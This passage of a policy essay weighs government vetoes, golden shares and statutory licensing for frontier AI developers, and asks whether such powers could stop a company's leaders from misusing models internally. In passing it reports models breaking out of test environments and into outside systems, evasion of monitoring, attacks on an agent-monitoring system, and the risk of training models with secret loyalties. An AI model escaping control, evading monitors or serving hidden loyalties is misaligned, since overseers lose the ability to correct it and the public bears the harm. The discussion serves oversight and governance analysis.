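Refusal also gives only temporary protection. Patel expects that within about a year of any breakthrough, many companies will be able to match it, and one of them will sell to the government. So on his own account, a principled developer can give the public and Congress time to respond, but cannot prevent the abuse. He also thinks the Pentagon may reasonably decline to depend on a supplier with a kill switch. He defends a company's right to refuse a sale on the government's terms, but not to punish the government for buying elsewhere,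 and he thinks the government likewise should not punish the company for refusing.

### Three companies and some vague words

A rule that binds a whole industry affects the government's friends as well as its enemies. An official who uses such a rule to punish one company has to hurt the others too, and they will complain. When officials instead decide case by case about three or four developers, they can punish one without hurting the others.

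Loose wording makes these decisions easier to abuse. Patel imagines how a would-be despot could use safety advocates' terms, such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk". Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the government's tariffs were misguided, a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance, or dangerously autonomous for rejecting improper orders.

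Favouritism could be harder to spot than punishment. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August 2026 by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and denies it to the Democrats. In the other, a president holds up one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which his family may have invested. Because the current process is secret, either could happen without voters hearing of it.

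The opponents' last argument is about whoever holds the power next. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, observed in June that Trump's purchases of company shares had helped create the precedent Bernie Sanders now wants to use. It argued that once the government starts buying stakes, the only dispute left is over who exercises the power and for what. Patel points to two laws that officials invoked to threaten Anthropic. Congress passed one in 2018 to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment. The other, the Defense Production Act, helped Harry Truman keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Patel picked these examples because they suit his case, but they do show that an official can use an old power against a target lawmakers never considered.

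### R Street's history of state shareholders

R Street, another free-market think tank, argues from history that government ownership of technology companies reliably produces stagnation and cronyism. But most of its cases involve ordinary shares, and a government can hold a veto without owning any.

Germany privatised Deutsche Telekom in 1996 but kept a substantial stake. According to R Street, the company used its privileged position to lobby for rules that protected its old copper network, and German broadband fell behind that of other European countries. The case has little bearing on a veto because it mainly concerns a company sheltered by a government that owned part of it. A government with only a veto over an AI developer would have no shareholding to protect.

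Airbus is a slightly better fit. When production of its A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs. A government that could veto factory closures might bargain the same way. But European governments had created Airbus, and R Street concedes that it became a serious competitor to Boeing.

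The Renault case comes much closer. In April 2015 the carmaker's board asked shareholders to keep a rule of one vote per share, although a new French law gave long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes. France's economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, which let the government block the board's resolution. The government used its shares as a veto to preserve its own influence, but it had to buy the votes publicly, with taxpayers' money. With a golden share, it could have blocked the resolution for free, so in this respect a veto without ownership is more tempting.

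R Street's remaining example, Trump's special share in US Steel, is an actual golden share. His administration invoked it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

Two of R Street's claims about this record are in tension. It cites research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finding that the failings of state-owned enterprises grow with the government's share, but it also says that a minority stake gives powerful control whatever its size. The first claim suggests that a veto with no stake would do the least damage. The claims are compatible only if the first is about company performance and the second is about control. The second claim is the one that matters for concentration of power, and the evidence for it is essentially Renault and US Steel.

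R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* offers a better precedent, from broadcasting. The US government owns no shares in television networks, but their stations need licences from the Federal Communications Commission, which gives it a regulatory veto over companies that produce speech. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's remarks about Trump, and boasted of "wins" over the media. The threats seem to have had an effect even though no licence was revoked. AI developers could be more exposed than broadcasters, because US courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

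### Whether cruder tools would do as well

Supporters of a veto can reply that a president without one will coerce companies anyway. Patel himself supplies much of the evidence. The federal government controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law and has contracts with the companies that sell Anthropic its chips and computing. Sometimes a threat is enough. FIRE, a free-speech group, describes a legal threat over a chatbot's unflattering ranking of Trump. Nobody filed a lawsuit, but FIRE has no doubt the threat put considerable pressure on the company to change its model's answers.

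The opponents' best answer is that crude tools are easier to recognise and fight. A judge can ask why officials are using a law written against foreign suppliers on an American company. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic after finding, as EFF reports, that their purpose was to punish the company. A bad motive would have been much harder to prove if an official had instead declined to approve Anthropic's next model under a law about catastrophic risk. Crude tools can also backfire. Patel suspects that if the Pentagon forced large suppliers to choose, they might one day give up Pentagon business rather than their AI provider's models.

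This shows that a new veto would add to the president's power, but not that the country is safe without one. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the administration's informal vetting of models is worse than a formal licensing agency would be. Londoño dislikes such agencies, but one set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas the White House can punish a company with any power it has available. Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, made the same complaint when trying to analyse the government's June action against Anthropic, because there was no text to work from and "no actual policy to criticize".

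So anyone who opposes a veto but leaves the older powers alone is defending the arrangement Londoño thinks is the worst available. A consistent opponent would also have to support narrowing those powers, which, like a statutory veto, requires an act of Congress.

### Spreading the technology instead

Some opponents would deal with concentrated power by giving everyone the technology. Their case was one side of an unusual public argument in the summer of 2026, which Axios describes in *AI's manifesto war*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests. A Chinese company had released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, with open weights, so anyone could download and modify it.

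On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary but could later become binding. On 24 July, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that open models help the people who defend computer systems. On 27 July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful open models. On 28 July, the same day as the employees' letter asking for ways to slow AI development, Zuckerberg's first statement presented broad access as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments.

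In his August essay, Zuckerberg argues that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win in court without deserving to, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same logic to hacking, business and government, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power in which people and institutions check one another. By this reasoning, a veto over releases threatens that balance because it keeps the strongest systems in fewer hands. In remarks reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group, former OpenAI director Helen Toner made the narrower point that many of the worst risks come from how companies use their models internally, and that extra barriers to release would lengthen the period in which only the companies have those models.

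Wide distribution also gives criminals the same models as everyone else. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He notes that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into, used openly available models to patch its systems. His answer is plausible for software, since a defender can find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. It is weaker for biological weapons. He says that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, that governments should control physical materials, and that developers should change course if harmful examples emerge. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Patel would instead outlaw destructive uses, much as countries banned particular weapons without taking over the industrial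 revolution, but this helps only if police can catch an attacker in time.

Zuckerberg also wants developers to share unfinished versions of new models with the US government, and he accepts that it might have a period of advantage in using them. Early access could help officials repair vulnerable systems, but it would also give the state the strongest AI before its citizens have it. He concedes that an AI improving itself on a fraction of the world's computing power might outmatch everyone else combined. To prevent this, he proposes that companies devote most of their computing power to ordinary people's goals, but nothing would compel them to do so.

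Critics doubt both Zuckerberg's theory and his motive. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and that governments should arrange a pause. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that several of his policy requests would help Meta, including looser limits on training data and legal protection for training on the outputs of other companies' models.

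The opponents' arguments are also in tension with each other. A developer's refusal can restrain the government only while capable models are scarce. Patel observes that once good open models are everywhere, officials can run one themselves without asking Anthropic or Google. He proposes laws against government surveillance and censorship, backed by a strong public norm. He also says that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it would be unacceptable for it to be a private company. His objection to state control therefore depends on a forecast that many companies will stay competitive.

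### What would bear the opponents out

A veto is more dangerous than the companies it restrains only if governments use it for purposes other than the stated one. The broadcasting threats and the Renault vote make such misuse plausible, but they come from other industries. Occasional misuse to save a factory would be a nuisance, but it would not lead to unchecked power. That would require officials to use the veto to influence what AI systems say, whom they serve or which orders they refuse.

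Courts, legislatures and elections must also fail to correct the abuse in time. The California ruling suggests that judges can act within weeks when they are allowed to review a decision and the motive is plain. Congress has a poorer record. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it, according to EFF. Elections come at fixed dates, which may be too late if a lead in AI lasts only months. An administration could also tilt the election in its favour by quietly giving its own party the best models for the campaign.

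## The case for a veto confined by statute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, no longer thinks companies alone should decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale, but he also thinks a government with advanced AI could escape the checks on its power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed giving the government a veto and keeping it narrow through the law that creates it.

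Anthropic has a stake in the law, which would govern its own products and those of its closest rivals. Critics accuse the company of seeking regulatory capture, and Amodei wrote that it would put substantial money behind its proposals. None of this makes the argument wrong, but readers have no reason to assume the company's intentions are good.

### Four dangers and a test

The veto would cover four risks. A model might help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons, or it might act outside its developer's control. It might also automate AI research, which could make the other three dangers arrive sooner. Officials could not use the veto to block a model for threatening jobs or criticising the president.

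Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the legislative proposal of the same name, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This spares small firms, but fixed thresholds can go out of date. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If developers keep getting more capability from less computing, a dangerous model could eventually fall below the computing threshold. Congress would then have to lower the threshold or let an agency do so.

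Before officials could refuse a release, a qualified third party would have to test the model for the four risks. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects as the tester. Officials would then use the results to decide whether the risk was unacceptable. A president who wanted to punish a company would need a bad test result or have to explain why a good one didn't count.

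Much depends on who chooses the evaluators. In Anthropic's summary, developers would engage their own independent evaluators. Under a similar arrangement in Illinois, AI companies will pay their auditors, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects the auditors to compete for customers by causing them as little trouble as possible. If the government chose the evaluators, an administration could favour those likely to find what it wanted. Bullock proposes federal rules on auditors' licences and conflicts of interest, which would help as long as the agency writing them was impartial.

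Amodei says that the law must protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Restricting the grounds for a veto provides some of that protection, but "loss of control" is a broad term. The despot Patel imagines could call a model dangerously autonomous because it rejected an improper order. The law would have to distinguish a model that breaks out of a test environment from one that declines to help with illegal surveillance, and engineers may find it hard to apply that distinction to a system that does both.

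Anthropic also asks for power to "block or deter" dangerous releases, which could mean two different things. Power to block would let the government decide whether a release happens, while power only to deter would leave that decision to the company and let the government fine it afterwards. Anthropic proposes fines that are tied to worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Fines give officials less affirmative leverage than a block, because a company confident of its case can go ahead and defend itself later, but they also do less to stop a catastrophe. Anthropic says policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models become more capable.

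### Limits on the government's own AI

Amodei would also limit what the state may do with AI. Like Davidson and Patel, he worries about armed machines that obey unlawful orders and about AI surveillance of every citizen. He would make autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

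A narrow veto cannot substitute for these limits. A president could build a loyal robot army from models that had passed all four tests. Congress could also pass the veto without the limits, which would give the executive a new power without restraining it. Amodei's claim to restrain both sides therefore depends on Congress adopting both the veto and the limits, and Axios reported that his ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

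Anthropic also opposes letting federal law override state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed. This would keep a further check in place, since California or New York could then still act against a developer that the federal government was protecting.

### From release to training

In June, Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He added that harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps fairly soon, if the strongest systems came to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. In November, he went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still opposed a general pause. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a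 much stronger model to help build the next one.

The extension follows from the fourth risk. A model can speed up AI research without ever going on sale, so an official who controls only releases cannot prevent this. But the extension also weakens the third-party test. Before training starts, evaluators can only predict what the model will be able to do, and a refusal based on a prediction is harder to prove wrong, including in court, than one based on tests of a finished model. Helen Toner, quoted by Encode, suggests bringing regulators in as advisers before a release, which might be preferable to giving them a veto. The government would get early warning without the leverage of a veto, though a company could ignore the advice.

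The waiting period leaves officials less discretion, because it would apply to every company whose new model was strong enough to trigger it. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger". If Zuckerberg is right about the value of a two-month lead, companies would lobby hard over that decision.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a rival proposal on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

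Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Their plan therefore gives a president no new power over developers, but it leaves the collective-action problem unsolved. When one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment in September, the company temporarily halted work on its strongest models and, Constantin reports, complained that it lost ground to competitors as a result. A company that ignored an agreed limit would avoid that setback. One attraction of the plan for people worried about concentration of power is that it could strengthen competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with helping to prevent such concentration. A shared limit would give slower companies time to catch up with the leader, provided the leader really stopped.

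### Measuring "much stronger"

Both proposals need a measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives ten possible next words equal probability at every step has a perplexity of ten. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, where the loss on each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word.

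A limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would make favouritism easier to spot. But Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity alone would be the wrong measure. It captures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the gains from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 凤凰网 reports his comparison of two OpenAI models, in which GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, at 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is the weaker model.

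Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make the figure look worse without weakening the model. A limit might push them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. He would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures track the dangers more closely, but they would give evaluators, and whoever appoints them, more to argue about.

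### How far AI resembles aviation

Amodei's model for the June proposal is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether new aircraft designs may fly in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the agency must issue a certificate once it finds that a design meets the published standards. The agency and the manufacturer settle in advance which rules apply and which tests will show compliance, according to FAA's *How it Works* (2026). In a formal appeal over a certification dispute, a senior official must give written reasons, and officials must disclose private contacts with the applicant about the appeal. Congress did not let courts review these appeal decisions, so the system relies heavily on clear standards.

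Having many applicants also helps. The FAA puts small propeller planes, large jetliners and electric aircraft that take off vertically through the same process. If an official invented a requirement to hurt one manufacturer, others could point to designs that had passed without it.

Above all, aviation engineers can quantify the risk of failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the limit for a critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion operating hours, and contrasts this with the lack of any such threshold in AI regulation. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 33 years. Engineers from either political party can check whether the evidence supports the figure.

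Congress could set published standards for AI, though it had not done so when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. Londoño complained that nobody knew what had made those models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Congress could not easily increase the number of applicants, however. Anthropic's thresholds would cover only a few companies, and the cost of frontier development keeps the number low anyway.

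Measurable failure is the hardest requirement to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how models behave in use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Hacking ability comes closest to aviation's standard, because evaluators can count the flaws a model finds. But even an exact count would not establish how much harm a release would do, since defenders would use the model too. For biological weapons and loss of control, nobody has an equivalent of aviation's one failure in a billion hours. Test results may therefore not show whether an official who judges the risk "unacceptable" is acting in good faith or retaliating against the developer.

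A trade dispute in January 2026 strained some of aviation's protections. President Trump threatened to "decertify" Canadian-made aircraft and impose a 50% tariff on them unless Canada approved several business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. A certification expert told Global News that the FAA does not withdraw approval without an extremely serious safety problem, and could recall only one such case, a helicopter with a record of accidents (*Can Trump decertify aircraft?*, 2026). *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026) reported that the agency did not appear to have authority to revoke certificates for economic reasons.

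Trump did not need a safety finding to threaten tariffs. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reported that Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification. But Canadian regulators approved the disputed jets within weeks, according to AP (2026). The timing does not prove that they gave in, because they had been waiting for Gulfstream to finish work on a fuel-icing problem and it may have done so. Still, the case suggests that clear criteria can make one power hard to misuse while leaving a president free to apply pressure with another.

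### Whether a narrow power stays narrow

Critics expect any veto to widen once officials have it. The James Madison Institute objected to a White House plan for security agencies to see new models before release, arguing that government chokepoints expand if nobody restrains them. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that technical decisions become political as soon as a company needs permission. Castro also notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop a model in months. If reviews of AI models were similarly slow, officials could block a model by not acting on its application.

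Amodei's own proposals give the critics some support. In five months he went from proposing a veto over releases to proposing one over training as well, before Congress had passed the narrower version. He can answer that the technology had changed and that he had said in June that more might be needed. But future officials will be able to give the same reasons for expanding a veto, in some cases correctly.

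Bullock, like Londoño, replies that the government already acts without a suitable law, as it did in June with export controls not designed for AI models. A statute could slow the spread of grounds for refusal, since officials who wanted a fifth would have to ask Congress, and Bullock notes that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. That restraint works only if companies can challenge a refusal in court.

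Congress was still some way from such a law in July. Bullock considered the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act the best federal framework yet proposed. Under the draft, a federal agency would license outside auditors, but he found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development, and he thought this made it harmful on balance.

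A narrow statute confines the executive only if it also replaces the broader powers that could be used for the same purpose. If the Commerce Department could still restrict a model that had passed the required tests, the company would have to satisfy the evaluators and then the president.

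## Whether an ownership veto can stop misuse by a developer's own leaders

A golden share works best against actions that require an outsider's cooperation. A sale made without the government's consent, for example, is typically void, and no sensible buyer will pay for a company that a court could take back. But a chief executive doesn't need a buyer to misuse an AI model inside the company, so an ownership veto may be a poor defence against an AI-enabled coup by a company's own leaders, one of the dangers that supporters of a state veto cite.

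### What the veto holder gets to see

The vetoes usually cover decisions about the company as property: selling it or its main assets, merging it with another company, moving its headquarters, closing major sites and changing its charter. The president's share in US Steel carries broadly similar vetoes. Such decisions normally go to the board or the shareholders and are documented, so the veto holder will usually hear of them in time to object.

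A developer's leaders could misuse AI through much smaller decisions, such as what to train a model to favour, who may use it before release, what those people may do with it, and who can read the logs of what each user asked and what the model did. Managers and engineers make decisions like these every day, often by changing a setting. The table below compares them with the usual list, assuming that the share brings no board seat and no right to information.

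| Route to misuse | Decision it needs | On the usual list? | Would the veto holder see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a model a secret loyalty to the leaders | An instruction about training | No | No |
| Keeping the best model for a few people | A change of access permissions | No | No |
| Using a version without safety filters | A choice of internal settings | No | No |
| Using a model for hacking or political plotting | Only the request itself | No | No |
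| Limiting who can read the logs | A change of access permissions | No | No |
| Replacing staff who might object with AI | Redundancies | Only if a major site closes | Only if a major site closes |
| Moving the best model to another company the leaders own | A sale or a licence | A sale usually, a licence perhaps not | Only if it counts as a sale |
| Abolishing a trust that can replace the directors | A charter change | Yes | Yes |

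Secret loyalties and exclusive access, the two routes that worry Forethought most in a company, don't require any of the decisions on the veto list. Adding model releases to the list would not help much, because a leader can take either route without releasing anything. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, companies may also increasingly hold models back to keep a competitive advantage, in which case a veto over releases would cover less.

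### Four gaps in one case

Suppose a government holds a golden share in a leading developer, with the usual list of decisions it can veto. The developer also has an independent trust that can replace its directors. The company finishes training a model much more capable than any on the market, and the chief executive restricts access to ten people, citing the risk of theft by foreign spies. This is a good reason and may be sincere. Legislators have been discussing breaking up the company, and the chief executive starts asking the model how to stop them. Forethought considers this kind of beginning the most plausible, where someone at first wants only a moderate amount of power.

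The company has not sold, closed or moved anything, and its charter is unchanged, so the minister who holds the share has nothing to veto. The government could have tried to add internal use to the list of decisions the minister can veto, but it would have struggled to define when the veto applied. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model inside a company may pass gradually from experiment to everyday use, with no single moment that counts as deployment. Engineers keep retraining it, connecting it to new tools and splitting it into variants. Even a version without safety filters is not suspicious in itself, because developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Anthropic, for instance, used one in a trial that measured how much a model could help people with virology.

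A veto may fail because the minister does not know that the model exists. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. A right to demand documents is of limited help, because an official has to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper find this flaw in a proposed federal law that would let the Energy Department obtain a developer's code and training data on request. The department would first have to find out which companies were covered, and a company that used its systems only internally might never come to its attention.

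**The ministry has too little time to act.** In May an engineer notices how much computing power the ten people are using and tells the ministry. The chief executive has already had the model for two months. Real developers have had similar head starts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch. These periods have tended to shorten, but a stronger model can do more each week. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If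 that is right, they could do about 24 ordinary weeks of work in six. A minister would spend some of those six weeks checking the engineer's story and taking legal advice.

Even if the minister moves quickly and a court reads the share's terms broadly enough to cover what the chief executive did, the court may have no effective remedy. It can declare a forbidden act void, which works for a sale or a charter change because it can return the shares or restore the old text. But it cannot make the chief executive forget a plan or undo the effect of messages that have already persuaded voters. If the model has helped to train a successor with a secret loyalty, deleting the original will not remove that loyalty from the successor.

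In September the company proposes something on the list for the first time, a charter amendment that would abolish the trust, and the minister refuses. The trust's survival has some value. But by then the bill to break up the company has failed and its sponsor has lost a primary election, so the chief executive keeps the job and control of the model.

### When the veto holder is an ally

The minister in this story wanted to stop the chief executive. But the estimate in Forethought's newsletter ranked a democratic leader's partnership with a leading AI company among the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power. If the two were partners, the minister would let the misuse continue, even with a longer list of vetoes and enough information to see it in time.

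The minister could even use the veto to protect the chief executive, by refusing a sale to owners who would install new management or a charter change that would strengthen the trust. A golden share normally has one holder, so if that holder is complicit, nobody else can use it. Legislators might hold hearings and the trustees might still act, but only if they found out what was happening, and the ministry would have no reason to tell them.

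### Reports, whistleblowers and auditors

The missing trigger is the easiest gap to close on paper. The share's terms could require the government's consent before the company trains a model above a certain size, or limits access to a model to fewer than, say, fifty people. But each new consent requirement gives the minister more to bargain with, which is what opponents of a veto fear. A duty to report the same events would inform the government without giving it the power to block them.

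The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law also forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when those employees report certain dangers. Large developers must give the same employees an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company. Officers and directors see these reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. If the engineer in the worked case had such a job, the law might have kept the chief executive from seeing a complaint that accused him or her.

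The complaint might not have qualified, though. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition leaves out a cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, however large the scale. It therefore leaves out such crimes when a company's leader directs an obedient model to commit them, because the leader provides the human oversight. An effective plan for winning elections would not count either.

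A more promising part of the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. LawAI concludes that the law protects any employee who reports a breach to the authorities, whatever their job. If a company promised in its framework to log everyone's use of unreleased models, including the chief executive's, an unlogged session would break state law, and any employee could report it. But each company writes its own framework and can leave that promise out.

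The law is also weaker than its sponsors first proposed. Amendments listed in a California Assembly analysis removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, kept assessments of internal use out of public view, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue a company needs to count as large. Regulators receive summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no independent means of checking them against the underlying data. The duties also apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have exceeded that threshold as of late January 2026.

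SB 53 would help least if a president and a chief executive were working together. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It still has an advantage over a golden share held by the president, because the reports go to state officials, who answer to different voters and may pass employees' complaints to the state legislature.

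The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the company heads signed in September, relies on people inside the companies and auditors they hire. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems get fixed.

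The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They promised only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

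Under the Accord, the audit reports go to the board committee, so a minister with a golden share but no board seat would have no right to see them. The White House's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but the task force was concerned with rogue behaviour by models. The Accord's controls are similarly meant to catch dangerous capabilities and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways, but a model that broke into a rival's network at the chief executive's request would be doing what its developer's leader intended. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is also the president's director of national intelligence, so reports to it would not help against a partnership that included the president.

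Auditors could still do a lot if their instructions covered a developer's leaders as well as its models. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators confidentially how many people have each level of access to internal models, how many can use versions with fewer safety filters, and whether the company logs every interaction. Charnock and colleagues, who mention concentration of power among the dangers of internal use, would add the seniority of the people with access and a list of forbidden uses. In the worked case, an auditor with this information would have learned in March that only ten people could use the company's best model, and could have asked why.

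Outside checks of this kind are new. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that external assessors were largely unable to examine internal use before release. But there is some evidence that outsiders can find problems when a company gives them access. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. Rein was testing defences against misbehaving AI, not against misuse by leaders, and he had Anthropic's agreement, which a chief executive with something to hide might withhold.

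### Acting before the harm

Periodic reports could easily miss a short episode. Suppose reports are due every 91 days and a company uses a model internally for 42 days, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If that use begins on a random date, the chance that no report falls due during it is 49 in 91, or about 54%. Even a report due in that time might contain only the company's own summary.

People who are already inside the company can respond faster. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Amodei's proposal to station evaluators inside AI companies would provide some of this oversight. Evaluators would still need access to the logs and someone independent of the chief executive to report to.

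Courts cannot undo misuse, so the best remedy is to make it difficult beforehand. Delaney and colleagues suggest requiring several people to authorise sensitive operations. They are mainly concerned with resentful employees and foreign agents, and a chief executive could get round the rule by choosing loyal subordinates as the other signatories. The rule would work better if one signatory answered to an outside body. Forethought wants security that holds even against senior executives, and audits of the model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties. It would also give several independent groups access to the strongest models, so that a plotter's opponents had comparable AI help. A government can require all of this by law without owning a share of the developer.

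### A board seat and a locked charter

Supporters of an ownership veto can reply that a golden share could include a board seat as well as veto rights. The government's director could then question executives and ask for records that an outside minister would never see. Recent measures have made such a seat more useful. Under SB 53, a large developer's directors receive employees' anonymous reports every quarter. Under the Accord, auditors report to a board committee, and the government's director could receive their findings if the company considered that director independent enough to join the committee. In the worked case, the government might have learned of the engineer's complaint by midsummer without a leak.

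A director, however, normally owes loyalty and confidentiality to the company, so the share's terms would have to specify what the director could tell the minister. The director would also depend on managers for much of the information, unless auditors or employees supplied it separately.

The stronger part of the reply is that a state veto could protect existing checks on a developer's leaders. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can rewrite its trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A veto over charter changes would stop them from doing so without the government's agreement. A veto over sales could likewise prevent leaders from moving the best models to a company that had no trust. The minister would not need to understand the models or read any logs, because charter changes and sales are both on the usual list of decisions that need state approval. A chief executive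 who wanted to misuse AI would then have to do it while others could still replace the directors.

The value of this protection depends on the trustees it keeps in place. Trustees who never hear of the misuse cannot respond to it, and a chief executive may be able to win them over without changing the charter. The legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough either, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. A locked charter can also protect trustees who side with the chief executive. Shareholders who wanted to change how trustees are chosen would need the minister's permission, and a minister allied with the chief executive would refuse.

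## The US Steel golden share held by the president

The golden share in US Steel was the US government's first, and President Trump holds it. A dispute over a plant in Illinois tested it within three months, so the case gives unusually direct evidence of what an American president does with an ownership veto.

### The price of a takeover

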